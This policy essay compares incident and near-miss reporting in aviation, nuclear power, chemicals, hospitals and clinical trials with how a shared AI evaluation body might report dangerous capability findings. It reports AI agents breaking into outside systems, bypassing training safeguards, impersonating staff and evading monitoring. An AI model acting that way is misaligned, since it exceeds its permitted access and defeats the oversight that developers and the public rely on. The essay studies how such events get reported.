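On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

Mandatory accident reports rarely cover events like United's. Operators must report deaths, serious injuries, substantial damage and certain incidents, such as in-flight fires. An aircraft that narrowly clears a mountain usually lands undamaged, and only the crew may know how close it came.

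The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more if the reports went to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2011) describes the procedure. The reporter's name is on a detachable strip of the form. NASA can use it to contact the reporter with questions, then time-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy. NASA staff remove other identifying details and pass urgent hazards to the FAA. The FAA has promised not to ask who filed a report, and its regulations forbid it to use the report in disciplinary proceedings. By 2011 NASA had run the system for more than 34 years without a breach of confidentiality.

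Reporters also get limited immunity if the FAA learns of their mistake from another source. Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and descends to 4,000 feet instead of 5,000, and a controller sees it on radar. The FAA can still find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
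- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She can prove, normally with the stamped strip, that she reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation or of when she should have known about it.

NASA lists much the same limits under the current version of the policy. If she had descended deliberately to look at a friend's house, she would have no immunity. If she had hit another aircraft, NASA would send her report to the accident investigators and the FAA with her name still on it. The immunity binds only the FAA, so an injured passenger could sue her. A report to NASA also does not replace any report the law requires.

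Many airlines also run their own safety action programmes. A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews each report, and the FAA takes no legal action over reports the committee accepts. Reports of deliberate recklessness, crime, falsification or drug or alcohol use do not qualify. The committee knows who made the report, so it can send a pilot for more training, which NASA cannot do.

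Airlines can also disclose their own violations to the FAA and avoid a fine if they stop the violation and fix its cause. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s without required inspections for fuselage cracks. With an FAA supervisor's knowledge, it then kept flying the planes for about another week before inspecting them all. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. Like Southwest, an AI developer could report a danger without dealing with it, leaving a model with a dangerous ability on sale.

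### Nuclear power

Under section 50.73 of the NRC's regulations, the operator of a nuclear plant must report events such as a shutdown required by its licence conditions, or a failure that could have stopped a safety system from working. The report must explain the cause, the consequences for safety, the planned repairs and any similar past events. The operator has 60 days to file it, but must telephone the NRC within hours about more urgent events.

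Part 21 of the regulations extends reporting to suppliers. Suppose a company that makes valves discovers that some of its springs crack. It normally has 60 days to work out whether this could create a substantial safety hazard. If it could, a director or responsible officer must notify the NRC within two days of learning this, and send a written report within 30 days. If the supplier cannot judge the hazard because it does not know where each plant uses the valves, it must tell its customers within five working days so that they can. A director who knowingly fails to notify the NRC can be fined personally.

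<br>

Under Part 21, a director does not have to report if he has "actual knowledge" that the NRC has been adequately informed. One company's report can therefore satisfy several companies' duties, but only if the others know about it. Assuming that another company had reported, as AI developers might have done after the breaches in Irregular's tests, would not be enough.

Besides reviewing plants, INPO asks plant workers for candid accounts of significant events, analyses them and sends reports to its members. It has also given these reports to the NRC, on condition that the NRC does not pass them on without INPO's consent.

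### Whether the public can see voluntary reports

In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for INPO's reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act gives the public access to federal records, but Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information. Under a 1974 precedent, information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would cause the provider substantial competitive harm.

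The NRC had trouble meeting this test because it admitted that it could force nuclear plants to hand over the reports. The case went back and forth between courts for years, and at one point appeals judges asked for testimony from ordinary plant workers on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit made that evidence unnecessary. It kept the old test for information that companies must provide, but held by seven votes to four that the government could withhold voluntarily provided information whenever the provider would not customarily make it public. INPO would not customarily make its reports public, so the NRC could withhold them. The majority thought it common sense that people would stop volunteering information if the government broke its promise of secrecy.

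The group had warned that agencies and companies could use such a rule to hide information by agreeing to make reports voluntary when the agency could have required them. It alleged that the NRC had planned much wider mandatory reporting until INPO offered a voluntary system instead. The majority replied that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that would make the most information public.

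Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, dissented, arguing that the reports would show how well the NRC was doing its job, which was the kind of information the Act was meant to reveal. She also objected that a company could now make information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom of doing so. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, according to the Department of Justice.

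The Supreme Court later made it easier to keep compulsory reports secret too. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture for each shop's yearly income from food stamps. The trial judge found that releasing the figures might cause some competitive harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered their release. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Freedom of Information Act does not require a showing of substantial competitive harm. Commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court left open whether the promise is necessary. It also saw no persuasive reason to give "confidential" a different meaning when the owner was required to submit the information.

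Justice Breyer, writing for three justices, would have required proof that disclosure would cause genuine commercial harm. He feared that agencies would otherwise withhold information out of "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia". A 2016 amendment may partly meet his concern, though it came too late for the newspaper's request. It allows an agency to withhold a record only if the agency foresees harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure.

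Before 2019, a developer that had to give an evaluation to a federal agency would often have had to show that publication would help its competitors in order to keep it secret. It would now have a good argument for secrecy if it normally kept such results private and the agency had promised confidentiality. Congress could still write a publication requirement into the law that created the reporting duty. The Act does not apply to records held only by a private body, so a journalist could not use it to get SAFA's files from SAFA.

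### Chemicals

Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately tell the EPA about information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk, though the EPA's guidance generally allows 30 days. As in Part 21, a company does not have to report if it actually knows that the agency has been adequately informed.

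The company decides whether a worrying result meets this standard, and the EPA usually does not know what studies the company has. By 1991 the EPA suspected that companies had failed to report many results, so it offered them lower penalties through the Compliance Audit Program. A company that joined would search its files and hand over anything it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects on people and $6,000 for each other study, up to a total of $1 million. The ordinary maximum penalty was $25,000 a day for each violation.

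More than 120 companies joined and submitted over 10,000 studies and reports, some of them many years old. They paid about $22 million in total.

These numbers suggest serious under-reporting, but they probably overstate how much companies had deliberately hidden. The cap encouraged companies to submit doubtful cases. A company with only animal studies would reach $1 million at its 167th study and pay nothing more for the rest. The standard for "substantial risk" was also vague enough that honest companies could disagree about it.

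The programme did not end the problem. In 1981 DuPont had found PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, in the blood of a worker's baby, which indicated that it could pass from mother to child during pregnancy. The EPA learned of this only in 2001, from a lawyer for residents suing the company. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects to settle claims that it had failed to report this and other information. It did not admit breaking the law.

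### Patient safety reports

Suppose a nurse almost gives a patient ten times the correct dose because two drugs come in similar bottles. The hospital may want to investigate but fear that its analysis will help someone sue. Under a 2005 federal law, it can send the analysis to a patient safety organisation, a private body that collects such analyses from many hospitals and looks for patterns. The analysis is privileged, so with narrow exceptions nobody can demand it for a lawsuit or use it as evidence.

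The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record. If the nurse had given the overdose, the patient could use that record to prove what happened, but could not see the hospital's frank discussion of why it happened.

The federal patient safety privilege also does not cover records that a hospital has to keep for other reasons. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not withhold incident reports that state law required just because it had placed them in its patient safety system.

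Hospitals can miss most errors even when reports are privileged. In 2012 the federal health department's inspector general estimated that hospital incident systems captured only about 14% of the events in which Medicare patients suffered harm. Staff often did not recognise the harm as something to report, and secrecy does little to fix that. Sharing was also slow. The first national figures compiled from patient safety organisations' data appeared in 2019, 14 years after the law passed.

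### Clinical trial results

If a drug company runs ten trials and publishes only the three that went well, doctors will think the drug works better than it does. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 therefore requires sponsors to post the results of many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the law leaves out many studies, including the earliest trials of new drugs. Sponsors of products that are not yet approved can get a delay. Detailed rules took effect in 2017 and allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day.

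*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) was the first published study of compliance with those rules. A search of the whole registry identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%) and either on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%), leaving 1,523 with no submitted results. The rate of timely reporting had not improved since July 2018.

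Companies reported 50% of their trials on time, compared with 34% for other non-government sponsors and 31% for the US government, according to Fierce Biotech's *More than half clinical trials still hidden from public view*. Sponsors that ran many trials also did much better than those that ran few, which suggests that some failures came from inexperience or poor administration. But once a trial was overdue, it was more likely to stay unreported if its sponsor was a company.

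DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, but found no record that it had imposed any. The agency told them it aimed for voluntary compliance and concentrated on higher-risk trials or sponsors with a history of violations.

The backlog then grew because a federal court ruled in February 2020 that the duty also covered trials from 2007 to 2017, as *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* explains.

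Later figures look slightly better but are hard to compare. In March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 sponsors after finding that 29.6% of the trials it had examined lacked required results, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. That would mean about 70% had reported, compared with 63.8% in 2019. However, King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the FDA did not say which period it had examined. The figure also does not show how many results arrived on time.

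The FDA normally begins enforcement with a "pre-notice" asking the sponsor to correct the problem. If that fails, it can send a formal notice and then seek a fine. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. After a campaign group petitioned it, the FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused the group's request to impose fines (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*). Duchesnay and Addex received letters in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

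### What each kind of reporting brings in

Voluntary reporting is most useful for learning about near misses and why they happened. A radar record can show that a pilot descended too far, but only the pilot can explain that two instructions sounded alike. She has little reason to do so if she could lose her licence as a result. An AI engineer who accidentally tested the wrong version of a model might also need assurance that reporting the mistake would not lead to punishment.

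These protections limit what other people can learn. The FAA cannot find out from NASA which pilot made a mistake, so it cannot check whether that pilot has improved. The public could not read INPO's reports, and patients cannot read a hospital's privileged analysis. Voluntary reports are also a poor guide to how often something happens. If reports of near misses double, flying may have become more dangerous, or pilots may have become more willing to report.

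Compulsory reporting can give a fuller count, but only if companies expect the regulator to notice a missing report and punish them for it. Nuclear operators face both risks because the NRC has inspectors permanently at each plant, who would notice an unexpected shutdown, and it can impose fines or close the plant. In the chemical industry, the fines were large, but the EPA could not see what was in companies' files. The Compliance Audit Program worked partly because it kept penalties low for companies that admitted they had failed to report.

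Clinical trials have the opposite problem. Anyone can see on the registry that results are overdue, but sponsors have had little reason to fear a fine. At the 2019 maximum of $12,103 a day, a sponsor whose results were a year late could owe about $4.4 million. If the sponsor thought the chance of being fined was 1 in 10,000, the expected fine would be about $440, probably less than the cost of preparing the results.

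Some sponsors do comply fully. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, examined trials behind the approval of drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Sponsors had posted results for only 10 of 101 trials that predated the 2007 law's requirements, but for all 41 that the law covered. The sample was small and included only approved drugs, whose makers had favorable results to report. But these companies also needed permission to sell their drugs from the FDA, which already had their data. They posted 78% of the results for the covered trials within 30 days of approval. AI developers do not need federal approval to release a frontier model, so a duty to report test results would depend more heavily on inspections and fines.

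## Who must be told what a shared AI evaluation body finds

Few AI laws require developers to report dangerous test results promptly. AI laws mostly require reports of harm that has already happened, whereas a shared evaluation body would mainly look for harm that a model could cause later.

Suppose Larch, one of the two developers in the earlier example, sends the body its next model. With safeguards off, the model completes 14 of 20 simulated break-ins, above the agreed threshold of 10. Larch has not released the model, and nobody has attacked anything with it. The result is a capability finding, which describes what a model can do, rather than an incident, which is an event such as a real attack or the theft of a model.

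A single test can produce both an incident and evidence of a model's capabilities. During one of Irregular's tests, a Meta model broke into another company and reportedly altered its internal environment (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). The break-in was also evidence of how well the model could hack. In October 2026, agents in a third-party evaluation probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and impersonated staff. They accessed no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

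### From the body to the member

The contract between Larch and the body would largely determine who at Larch first learns of a result. If the tester emails only the engineer who arranged the evaluation, the result may go no further, either because the engineer wants to repeat the test before telling anyone or because a manager suppresses it, as Rowan's manager did. The contract could instead require the body to send every result above a threshold to the executive who approves releases and to an independent board committee.

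It is less clear whether Larch legally knows a result before the body reports it, for example when the body's staff score a test on Monday and send the result on Friday. American courts generally treat a company as knowing what its agents know, if the knowledge is material to the agents' work for it. An agent acts on the company's behalf and under its control. A body that chooses its own tests and takes no instructions about its conclusions may not be Larch's agent, so the more independent the body is, the weaker the case for attributing its knowledge to Larch.

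The rule also has an exception for facts that an agent must keep secret for someone else. If the body discovered a trick while testing Rowan's model and had promised Rowan confidentiality, Larch would probably not count as knowing about the trick, even if it also worked on Larch's model.

No known ruling applies these principles to AI evaluators. The reporting laws refer to the developer's own knowledge and do not mention an evaluator's. California's deadline runs from the developer "discovering" an incident. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the deadline runs from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

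In July, Anthropic told Irregular about the fault in Irregular's tests, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. If a 72-hour deadline had applied and Irregular's knowledge had counted as OpenAI's, OpenAI would have had one day left when it found out. A contract could avoid most such disputes by requiring the body to notify the member within hours. A developer that asked the body to hold back bad results until after a launch would be in a much worse position, because courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

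### Incident deadlines

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training has set), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
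- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses the AI Act's term "serious incident" and sets deadlines according to the type of harm. The Illinois deadlines come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

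| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | Does Larch's finding trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
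| Illinois (SB 315, from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one has occurred | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | No |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |

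All three states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This requirement would not cover Larch's finding either, because it applies only after an incident.

Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident requires no harm, and a shared body's tests would seldom produce an incident of that kind. If the body tests whether a model will disable monitoring, the exclusion for evaluations applies. If the model unexpectedly disables the body's monitoring during a hacking test, Larch could argue that the law covers only deception against the developer. The exclusion is sensible, since otherwise every test that elicits deception might require a report to the state. But it means a state could remain unaware of a model that deceives evaluators until the model also deceives its developer in ordinary use.

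Even the hospital attack might not be reportable in these states. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, and the harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. An attack that a criminal group directed and that injured ten patients would fall outside this definition. It also might not count as a loss of control, because the model did what its users asked.

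The European definition is broader. Disrupting a hospital could be a serious incident even if few patients were hurt. If the disruption of critical infrastructure were serious and irreversible, the developer would have two days to report it after learning that its model was involved, which may be long after the attack.

The developer itself must report any incident that requires reporting. Unlike the nuclear and chemical rules, New York's text has no exception for a developer that knows the state has already been informed. If SAFA filed a report, as members of the public may, the member would still have to file its own.

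SAFA's testers might also be reluctant to report. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing certain safety employees who disclose a serious danger, but it probably does not protect another organisation's staff. General whistleblower law protects employees who reasonably believe they are revealing a violation of law, but building a model that can break into networks is not in itself illegal.

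### Reports to governments without an incident

California could still learn of Larch's finding through a separate reporting duty. Large developers must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state accepts these summaries confidentially through the same portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. New York and Illinois have similar requirements.

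If Larch's programmers already use the new model, any assessment of risks inside the company should take its hacking ability into account. There may be no internal use to assess if the model is only on a test server. Even when the duty applies, a quarterly summary could arrive after the 30-day pre-release testing period Hassabis proposed.

The EU Code comes closer to requiring a report of the finding itself. Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time they put the model on the European market. The report must include any available reports from independent outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The AI Office should therefore learn of the break-in result if Larch releases the model in Europe, but may not if Larch shelves the release and keeps using the model internally.

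### Reports to the public

Larch does not have to publish anything when it sends a model to an evaluator. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, but its definition of "deploy" excludes providing a model mainly for evaluation. Larch therefore has to publish this report only if it releases the model.

If Larch does release the model, the transparency report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments Larch carried out under its own framework, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". New York uses the same words, and Illinois has the same requirement. None of them expressly requires Larch to name the evaluator or publish its score or conclusions.

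Larch might therefore write that an outside body spent three weeks testing the model for cyber risks. A hospital reading that would learn that the body was involved, but not that there were 14 break-ins. If the test was part of the assessment under Larch's framework, Larch would also have to summarise the result. Otherwise, Larch might argue that it could leave the result out. But it could not use the omission to give a materially misleading impression of the risk, because all three states prohibit false statements.

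Larch could also redact the report to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It would normally have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The steps the model took to break in are a good candidate for redaction. Removing the fact that the model exceeded the threshold would be much harder to justify, because that fact would give attackers little help.

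The public will learn even less from incident reports, which California and New York exempt from their public records laws. California's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later and Illinois' in 2029. These annual reports will give combined, anonymous information.

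### Reports to other members

None of these laws requires Larch to warn its competitors, and the main existing channel for doing so is voluntary. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists them as exploitable flaws, such as ways around a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as offensive hacking. Larch's break-in result would fit the last category.

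The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. They may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. A company that learned of Larch's result could test its own model the same way, but could not use the result to plan a rival product. Passing a warning to a government or to customers is not on the list.

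Little is known about how well this works. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which had helped them improve their safeguards. It did not say how many warnings they had sent, how quickly, or whether any concerned an unreleased model. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) had said it was unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

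The best-documented use of the Forum protects the companies' businesses as well as the public. In April 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was sharing information through the Forum about attempts to copy American models by training others on their answers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Developers fear that such copies could lack safeguards, but they also lose customers to the copies. A member has less reason to share a finding like Larch's, because doing so could reveal that the member has a powerful model close to release.

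A shared body could reduce this problem by sending members the attack method without naming the model. Antitrust law would probably allow this more readily than an agreement about who may release what.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how long a warning can take when nobody has agreed who must receive it or by when. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes the agent as a prototype that bypassed safeguards during training. The agent reached private files. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, says there was no indication that it had obtained citizens' personal data. The agent also accessed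 three other systems.

According to the same account, OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September. Its message went to a general email inbox that officials checked once a day. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports that OpenAI later apologised for the breach and its slow response.

OpenAI took about six to ten weeks to discover the breach, and then about two to six weeks to report it. A requirement to report within 72 hours of discovery would have removed almost all of the reporting delay, but only better monitoring could have led to earlier discovery. A named official to call would have been better than a general inbox, but officials checked the inbox daily, so using it can't have added much to a delay of weeks.

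The American state laws might not have helped either. Nobody appears to have been injured, so the breach would have counted as a critical safety incident only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the definition requires. California's law also provides for sharing reports with state and federal authorities, but does not mention foreign governments.

The Australian government reviewed the case and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It released the recommendations on 10 November but has not published the full review. One recommendation was to consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour, and cyber incidents involving AI agents, by set deadlines. Another was to explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The review also suggested criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation and a new "failure to prevent"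 offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

On the same day, it announced that frontier AI companies would have to notify it "rapidly" of incidents. It has not defined an incident or set a deadline. The announcement did not mention "limited use" protection, which Piper Alderman describes as restricting when the authorities can use certain voluntarily disclosed information against the company in enforcement action. A parliamentary committee had recommended expanding this protection in October.

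The new offence makes this gap more important. Suppose a developer reports that its agent entered a hospital's network after an engineer had switched off an alarm. Without protection, prosecutors could use the report to help convict the developer of failing to take reasonable steps. With limited-use protection, they might have to prove the case from other evidence, such as the alarm's records. The developer could still be punished, but reporting promptly would not make its position much worse.

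Australia's plan could give the government evaluation findings as well as incident reports. Officials told Information Age that the country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the compulsory evaluations, so the government would already know about any dangerous ability the institute found.

### Three designs for a shared body

Published accounts of SAFA's planned rules on incident reports do not explain what SAFA would do with a finding like Larch's. There are three main possibilities.

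**Findings could stay confidential among members.** Nuclear plants exchange event reports through INPO in a similar way. Companies would share near misses, flawed tests and new attack methods that they would hesitate to publish, and a warning could reach every member within hours. The main drawback is that the companies with most to lose from bad news would decide whether anyone else heard it. Unlike nuclear plants, SAFA's members have no regulator like the NRC that would hear of many problems anyway, and outsiders such as hospitals would not see what members shared.

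**The body or the member could be required to report findings to a government, with some protection for whoever reports.** The duty would resemble the NRC's rule on nuclear defects, which applies even if no accident has happened. The protection would resemble the limits on punishment for pilots who report to NASA. The duty would cover a dangerous model that a developer used internally and never released. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral rule would do something similar for the most serious cases.

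The main drawback of compulsory reporting is that it gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly or to score doubtful results below the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing triggers a duty to report. The concern is reasonable, though the Forum's own members would have to file the reports. Requiring developers to report a finding whether or not they had shared it would reduce this problem. Protecting developers who report also has a drawback, since a regulator might be unable to use a developer's own admission against it.

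**The body could publish findings with redactions.** Clinical trial registries work similarly, and from 2028 Illinois will require developers to publish a redacted copy of their compliance audit reports within 30 days of receiving them. If the body listed every evaluation before it began, outsiders could see when a result was missing, and customers could compare models. The main drawback is that the details most useful for checking a result may also be the most useful to criminals. Removing them could leave a document that nobody outside the company can assess.

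The designs can be combined. In Larch's case, the body could tell the government within three days, send the attack method to other members after Larch had had a chance to fix the immediate weakness, and publish the score when Larch released the model, or after a fixed period if it did not. The case for telling the government is the strongest, because it is the only recipient of the three that could protect people outside the industry without also informing attackers. But the government can do this only if it has officials who can understand the finding and act on it.

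A trial period could show which design to favour. Inspectors could read a random sample of the body's files and count the serious findings that never reached the intended recipient. If members voluntarily passed on nearly all serious findings, compulsory reporting would add little. Researchers could also check whether developers ran fewer or weaker tests after a reporting duty began, how long recipients took to fix reported problems, and whether attackers used methods from published reports.

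The first official figures will be hard to interpret. If California's January report lists no critical safety incidents, developers may have been careful, they may have failed to notice or report incidents, or the legal definition may exclude most of what went wrong. Comparing the report with SAFA's findings would help distinguish between these explanations, but California would need a way to obtain those findings.
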